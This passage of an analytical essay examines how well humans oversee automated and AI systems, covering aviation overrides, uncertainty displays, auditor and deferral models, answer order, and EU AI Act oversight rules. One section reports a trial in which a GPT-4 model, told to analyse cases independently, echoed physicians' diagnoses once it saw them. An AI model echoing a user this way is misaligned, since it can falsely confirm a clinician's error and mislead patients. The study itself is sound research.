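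None of these cases alone shows that operators should have more power over automation, or less. A lock that kept the emergency pumps running would have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island. The flight computers on Qantas 72 had something like that lock, a stall protection that the captain could not immediately overrule, and it injured more than a hundred people. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, warn that designs meant to protect a system from error-prone people can also remove people's ability to step in. That is true, but people who keep this ability will sometimes use it when the automation is right.

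### What accident reports leave out

Accidents are a badly skewed sample of overrides. If a pilot corrects a fault and lands on time, there is no accident to investigate. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), compares this with a problem the statistician Abraham Wald worked on in the Second World War. The military planned to armour bombers where returning planes had bullet holes, but Wald pointed out that the armour should go where those planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not returned. Accident reports have the opposite bias, because the successful flights are missing from the data.

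Accident records leave out events like one that a pilot reported to a confidential US database. The pilots of an Airbus in the A320 series were discussing a possible change of runway when the aircraft began to descend too early. It did not respond to the autopilot's control panel, and they stopped the descent about 400 feet below where they should have been. *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning* (Holbrook, 2021) reproduces the report, in which the pilot calls such deviations "a daily occurrence" and says that the airline had already told its crews how to handle them. Pilots choose whether to file these reports, so the reports can't show how common the problem was.

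Observations from ordinary flights provide better evidence. Airlines let trained observers sit in the cockpit and record what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. PARC/CAST, a joint working group of the FAA and the industry, obtained summaries of such observations from 9,155 flights around the world. Aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights. A "threat" is anything that complicates a flight and could reduce its safety margin. Malfunctions were also a factor in more than half of the 20 serious incidents that the group reviewed, but in only 15% of the 26 accidents. The group took the incidents, which had stopped short of being accidents, as cases in which pilots had contained the danger. In one, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 went out of control near Perth in 2005 because software used data from a sensor already known to be faulty. The pilots had no specific instructions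 for this and still landed safely.

The contrast between 50% and 15% suggests that pilots are good at keeping malfunctions from becoming accidents. The evidence is weak, though, because the group chose incidents and accidents relevant to how pilots manage the flight path, and warned that its figures do not represent all such events.

### NASA's 157,000 to one

The NASA researchers used the 20% figure to estimate how often pilots help compared with how often they do harm. Between 2007 and 2016 the world's airliners made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. Other studies had attributed up to 80% of accidents to human error, which would be 310 of the 388. If pilots also intervened to handle a malfunction on 20% of the flights that ended safely, that makes about 48.8 million interventions, and

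48,800,000 / 310 ≈ 157,000

In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA team concludes from what it calls a thought exercise that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every human error that contributed to an accident. The article appeared in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union campaigning against plans to fly airliners with fewer pilots.

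The arithmetic is right, but the number doesn't measure how well pilots catch automation failures. The observers counted flights on which a malfunction was a threat. NASA's version describes these first as flights on which pilots intervened, and then as flights that pilots kept safe. Many of the malfunctions probably had nothing to do with automation, because any equipment that stops working properly counts as a malfunction.

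Most of these flights would have ended safely even if the pilots had done nothing about the malfunction, but nobody knows how many would not have. If one in 10,000 would have ended in an accident, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, far more than the 310 attributed to human error. If it was one in a million, they prevented about 49. The number prevented equals the number attributed to human error at a rate of one in 157,000, so NASA's ratio is better read as a break-even point. Pilots probably prevent far more accidents than they cause on today's aircraft, but partly because manufacturers design those aircraft assuming that a pilot will deal with faults. We can therefore infer little from the ratio about an aircraft built to fly without a pilot.

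The comparison also counts pilots' good actions on every flight but their mistakes only when an accident followed. The same observers saw many mistakes on flights that ended safely. Airlines generally expect pilots to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, but pilots landed after 97% of the unstable approaches in the PARC/CAST data. Nearly all of those landings were uneventful. NASA's calculation doesn't count the ones that ended safely against pilots, and it also leaves out false overrides that did no damage.

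The accident reports and the observers' summaries don't show how often operators catch automation's errors, because they don't count those errors separately. Laboratory experiments do count them separately, and in one experiment airline pilots missed about half of the problems that their automation failed to report. The observations on ordinary flights are a good reason not to apply that figure directly to real cockpits, where pilots have more cues and usually more time.

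### Testing an override before relying on it

The accidents support counting a human override as protection only after engineers have tested it under realistic conditions. In its assessment, Boeing relied on a pilot override that it had tested without most of the alarms. Airbus's first procedure for the faulty unit looked simple but needed two corrections. At Three Mile Island, the designers had let operators turn down the emergency pumps, and the earlier incident at Davis-Besse had shown how operators might misuse that control.

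The NTSB recommended something close to this rule. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alarm that could accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA and the industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

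A realistic test would start from the underlying fault, such as a broken sensor, so that all its side effects appear. It would use ordinary crews who don't know what is coming. It would continue until they had safely landed or shut down the plant, since the Ethiopian crew found the right switches and still crashed. It would also include false alarms and cases where the automation is right, so that false overrides show up.

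Even a good test can justify only modest confidence. If 30 crews face a fault and all of them handle it, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in 1,000 would miss the fault takes about 3,000 crews with no misses, and no manufacturer is likely to run a test that large. If a design is safe only when people almost never miss the fault, testing can't show that it is safe, and the engineers have to fix the automation instead, as Airbus eventually did.

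## Which arrangements help people catch more failures?

Airbus could redesign its software because investigators had found the fault. A hospital or court often doesn't know which groups its classifier fails on, so it has to rely on the person who sees the output. It can still change how that person works, for example by displaying the model's confidence, hiding doubtful advice, giving the person some cases without any advice, or having the person answer first. It can also train people on the system's mistakes. Several of these arrangements need a signal that a case is doubtful, and on rare inputs that signal can be missing.

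### Showing how unsure the model is

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. An answer with a probability of 95% counts as confident, and one with 55% as doubtful. Another method trains several versions of the model and measures how far apart their answers are. If version k gives the probability p_k, and the average over all versions is p̄, then

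disagreement = average of (p_k − p̄)²

Both measures can fail on an unfamiliar case. Suppose a classifier trained on adults looks only at r, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, and calculates the probability of an enlarged heart as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−40(r − 0.5)))

Low-confidence warnings can miss failures on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model trained on adults estimates the probability of an enlarged heart from the ratio of heart width to chest width. Its confidence rises with distance from the cut-off, and an unfamiliar input can lie far from the cut-off. With invented numbers, an adult with a ratio of 0.52 gets a probability of 69%, while a healthy infant, whose heart naturally fills more of the chest, has a ratio of 0.60 and gets 98%. A warning that appears below 90% confidence would alert the doctor to the adult but not the infant. Comparing ten versions of the model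 would not help much if they all learned from adults, because they would have nearly the same rule and would agree about the infant.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how people treat uncertain scores when they get no warning. A selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 with each application, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but had learned from slightly different years of data. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw, and the officers had no sign that another model disagreed.

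Among the applicants with two different scores, officers admitted 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. With an admission rate of about 4%, one extra point would still raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

The officers also had recommendation letters, which the models lacked, and the university presented the score as a rough guide. They may have ignored the score, or used it but given little weight to small differences. Either way, a warning probably adds little when people already rely little on a score. The experiment can't show whether the officers caught errors, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

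Uncertain advice can make people less accurate on tasks that have a right answer. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average. It helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and the AI's uncertain recommendations made radiologists perform worse. This study and the trial of traffic-light warnings for physicians give good reason to mark or hide uncertain outputs. But this only works when the software can measure its uncertainty, which excludes cases like the infant with a score of 98%.

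### Hiding doubtful advice

An *auditor model* is a program that predicts when another program's prediction is likely to be wrong and hides that prediction from the user. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested three versions on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The tasks were to predict on arrival whether a patient would soon need intensive care or die, and to predict just before a patient left whether they would return within 30 days.

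The researchers simulated clinicians by changing real clinicians' past decisions according to fixed rules. A simulated clinician accepted a prediction only if it was worse than the clinician's own assessment. In those cases, the clinician always accepted it for some patients, such as the elderly and those with many chronic conditions, and 20% of the time for everyone else. The table shows the AUC for each arrangement, and the last column gives the range across the three auditors.

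| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Leaving, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |
| Arriving, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Arriving, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |

Hiding predictions helped where clinicians were better than the model and hurt where they were worse. In most rows, results with an auditor were close to those of clinicians alone, which suggests that the auditors hid most of the predictions that would have changed a decision. For patients who were leaving, a hospital could have benefited nearly as much, or more, by not using the model.

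Real clinicians might behave differently. Brown and colleagues worry that people would learn to trust any prediction the auditor lets through, including those with new kinds of error it can't recognise. A missing prediction could also reassure them, as a missing mark apparently reassured readers of mammograms. The records are also flawed because they count a clinician's urgent rating of an arriving patient as a mistake if quick treatment prevented the crisis. The outcomes of asthma patients in the pneumonia data were misleading for the same reason.

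Brown and colleagues compared white patients with others, men with others, and people under 50 with older people. With the realistic model, hiding doubtful predictions often narrowed the gaps between these groups compared with showing every prediction. None of these groups is rare, though. An auditor learns from the model's mistakes on past patients, and few of those mistakes involve a rare group. If the auditor did learn that the model fails on a group, it might hide nearly all the advice about that group, including the good advice.

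### Handing cases to a clinician

Under *deferral*, the model decides some cases alone and a clinician decides the others without seeing the model's answer. The clinician therefore can't follow wrong advice from the model, but how many failures are caught depends on which cases the clinician gets.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, described an influential early system called CoDoC, which a medical journal published the following year. It needs only the score z that an existing diagnostic model gives to an image. From past cases with a known diagnosis, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score. It defers when

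P(clinician right | z) > P(model right | z)

after weighting missed disease against false alarms as the hospital chooses.

Dvijotham and colleagues simulated this on the past mammograms of 25,856 British women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third sometimes settles a disagreement. Using CoDoC before the radiologists reduced the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The programme would have called back 41 women in 1,000 instead of 48 while finding as many cancers.

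Deferral can't help when the score doesn't indicate where clinicians do better. The team also tested five commercial products that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them but didn't help the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule might have worked, the researchers trained a very flexible one on the test answers, and even that gained almost nothing.

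The most encouraging result for groups concerns women over 70, for whom the mammography model raised significantly more false alarms than the radiologists did. CoDoC had no information about age, but it still handed more of these women's mammograms to radiologists and recovered much of the lost accuracy, though it did no better than the radiologists alone. Deferral can therefore partly correct a model's failure on a group that nobody has identified in advance, presumably because the model's mistakes about older women tended to have uncertain scores. However, women over 70 are not a rare group in breast screening.

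Mistakes that a model makes with high confidence are harder to catch. Suppose 1,000 patients have scores in the model's most confident range, and ten of them belong to a rare group. The model is right about 98% of the others but only four of the ten, or about 974 patients in total. Clinicians would be right about 92% of all 1,000, including nine of the ten. Because the model is more accurate overall, a rule based only on the score will leave all 1,000 patients to it.

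Adding the patient's group to the rule would solve this if there were enough examples. Suppose the clinicians' true accuracy on the group is 80%, the model's is 60%, and their errors are independent. In more than one in five samples of ten patients from the group, the clinicians will do no better than the model. A rule trained on one of those samples would have no basis for handing these patients over to the clinicians.

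Deferral can work even with a small sample. Dvijotham and colleagues found that deferral thresholds chosen directly from a small dataset can be badly off, because many different thresholds fit it equally well. Smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores gave better results. When they moved the British model to an American clinic, where it was less accurate, 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the model and the clinicians. A hospital whose patients all differ from the training data could do the same. This is harder when rare patients are scattered among ordinary ones, because someone has to know what the rare patients have in common before collecting 40 of their cases.

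Later methods try to build patient groups into the system. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train a separate predictor for each group, along with a program that decides how much weight each predictor and the clinician should get for a given image. Their method needs group labels only during training, whereas an earlier fairness method needed them when a hospital used it. The team reports that the new method balances accuracy, fairness and clinicians' time better than methods that handle these goals separately. But the labels are for sex, age and race, so patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain would not get their own predictor unless somebody had already labelled them.

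Another difficulty is that the theory behind deferral often assumes a stable mix of cases. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges this assumption in its own analysis. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) advises users to check that the system is not keeping too many cases on which the model is unreliable. For a rare group, examples are scarce for this check, just as they are for training.

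### What the clinician receives

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using training data in which 3% of patients had a collapsed lung. When the methods could hand over a tenth of the images to a doctor, they handed over between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs and left the rest with the model. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test images as in the training data, they would appear in roughly 12% to 16% of the doctor's cases instead of 3%. That should weaken the prevalence effect, which makes people miss rare targets.

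The same team then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images, all passed on by a deferral system, as smooth or not smooth. Some participants got a balanced mix, while others got far more of one type. Those with a very lopsided mix were less accurate on the common type, whichever type that was.

The prevalence effect would have made them worse on the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct judgements after a long run of the same answer, as students do when every exam answer seems to be B. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and a radiologist would be unlikely to expect half of all patients to be ill. But a radiologist used to ordinary screening might be just as wrong about the mix among deferred cases, so it would be sensible to tell them what to expect.

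### Who answers first

A hospital can ask clinicians to record their own answer before they see the model's. This doesn't depend on the software flagging a case as doubtful, so it also covers mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an older language model. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other group answered first, pasted its answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

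Physicians scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when the model answered after them and 85% when it answered before them. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

This result is weaker evidence against judging first than it seems, because the model alone scored 87% and physicians generally gained by following it. Everett and colleagues suggest that the model's answers are more persuasive when they come first, which raises scores if the model is usually right but would do harm in the cases where it is wrong. They planted no errors, so the trial doesn't provide a catch rate for either order.

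The order also affected the model's independence. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before comparing its answers with the physician's. When it could already see the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had seen only the case. The sample was small, with 29 cases for each order, but the difference is very large. The model could therefore repeat a physician's mistake and appear to confirm it. The obvious remedy is to give the model only the case and have software compare the two sets of answers afterwards.

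In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians who had AI help with kidney cases included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it. Clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, but they had few opportunities to do so. The model alone was right 77.1% of the time, so if errors were independent, a clinician would have been right and the model wrong in only about one case in twelve (0.372 × 0.229).

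Evidence on timing is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they worked in sequence with it. The analysis measured overall performance, which can improve even when the catch rate falls.

A clinician who answers before seeing the model's answer can still be swayed by it afterward. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians answered first, but some then switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. The hospital therefore also needs a rule for disagreements. Amoei and colleagues would treat each disagreement as a safety signal, and they advise reviewers to look closely at rare and atypical cases even when the clinician and the model agree. On a rare group, this arrangement can't fix errors that the clinician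 and the model share, but it records the errors that the clinician could have caught. Answering first also took about a minute and a half longer per case among physicians who followed the instructions in Everett and colleagues' trial.

### Practice with failures

Telling people that a system makes mistakes seems to do little to protect them from those mistakes. Amoei and colleagues report that physicians in the Pakistani trial lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when they received wrong advice, even though they had AI training.

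Seeing a system's actual errors might work better, but experiments that gave people feedback on them have had mixed results. Feedback after every case barely helped the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study or most of the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. But people in DiSorbo and colleagues' experiments corrected the AI much better when they saw only unusual cases.

One possible reason for the difference is that people learn more easily from errors of the same kind when they see them together. A hospital could show its radiologists twenty collapsed lungs that the classifier missed because there was no chest drain, then test them on a realistic mix of cases. The test should also count false overrides, since people who have just seen twenty failures may start to overestimate how often the classifier fails.

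Such training can only cover known failures. The developer may be able to fix these in the model, so training is most useful while the hospital waits for a fix or if there isn't one.

### What the law expects of people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, but this is a modest safeguard, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

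Critics object that such rules assume abilities people don't have. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that American, European and international health bodies all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, but calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably catch errors while also caring for patients. The article describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool has flagged as probable cancer. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy, but rejecting it means doing extra paperwork and reassuring the patient. The doctor may also be liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right. A doctor can therefore recognize a tool's error and have full authority to override it, yet still have good reasons not to.

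According to Lee and colleagues, Ben Green's 2022 paper on government algorithms made a broader objection, that governments have repeatedly used oversight requirements to justify systems without fixing their underlying problems. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a similar argument from *The Lancet*, that time pressure and automation bias often reduce oversight to a quick approval. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, as it did in the nephrology trial. Where this happens, giving people the last word may lower average accuracy, although it might still raise accuracy for a rare group.

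Some of these objections are about poor working conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four requirements: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A hospital can provide all four, which would help the thyroid specialist but would not help a radiologist notice that a classifier fails on a patient group she sees once a year.

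For failures of that kind, Gaube and colleagues propose dividing the work between someone who checks individual outputs as they appear and others who review results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The pneumonia researchers, the auditors of the chest X-ray classifier and the critics of the British transplant score all found failures by looking across many cases. A law that requires only one person to check individual outputs would leave out much of what has worked.

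Defenders can also reply that oversight serves accountability as well as safety, as Gaube and colleagues describe. Someone has to be able to explain a decision, answer for it and change it. This defence holds only if that person has real control. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and Toro-Tobon argues that clinician review is already shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

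The case for a right of appeal is stronger, because an appeal doesn't require the overseer to notice anything. The patient or prisoner raises the problem, and may know a fact that never reached the system. Sarah Meredith, for example, understood what was wrong with her transplant score but had nobody to appeal to. An appeal can correct a mistake about a very rare kind of person, even one the system made with high confidence. It can't help people who never learn that a program was involved, such as defendants whom police don't tell about a face recognition search.
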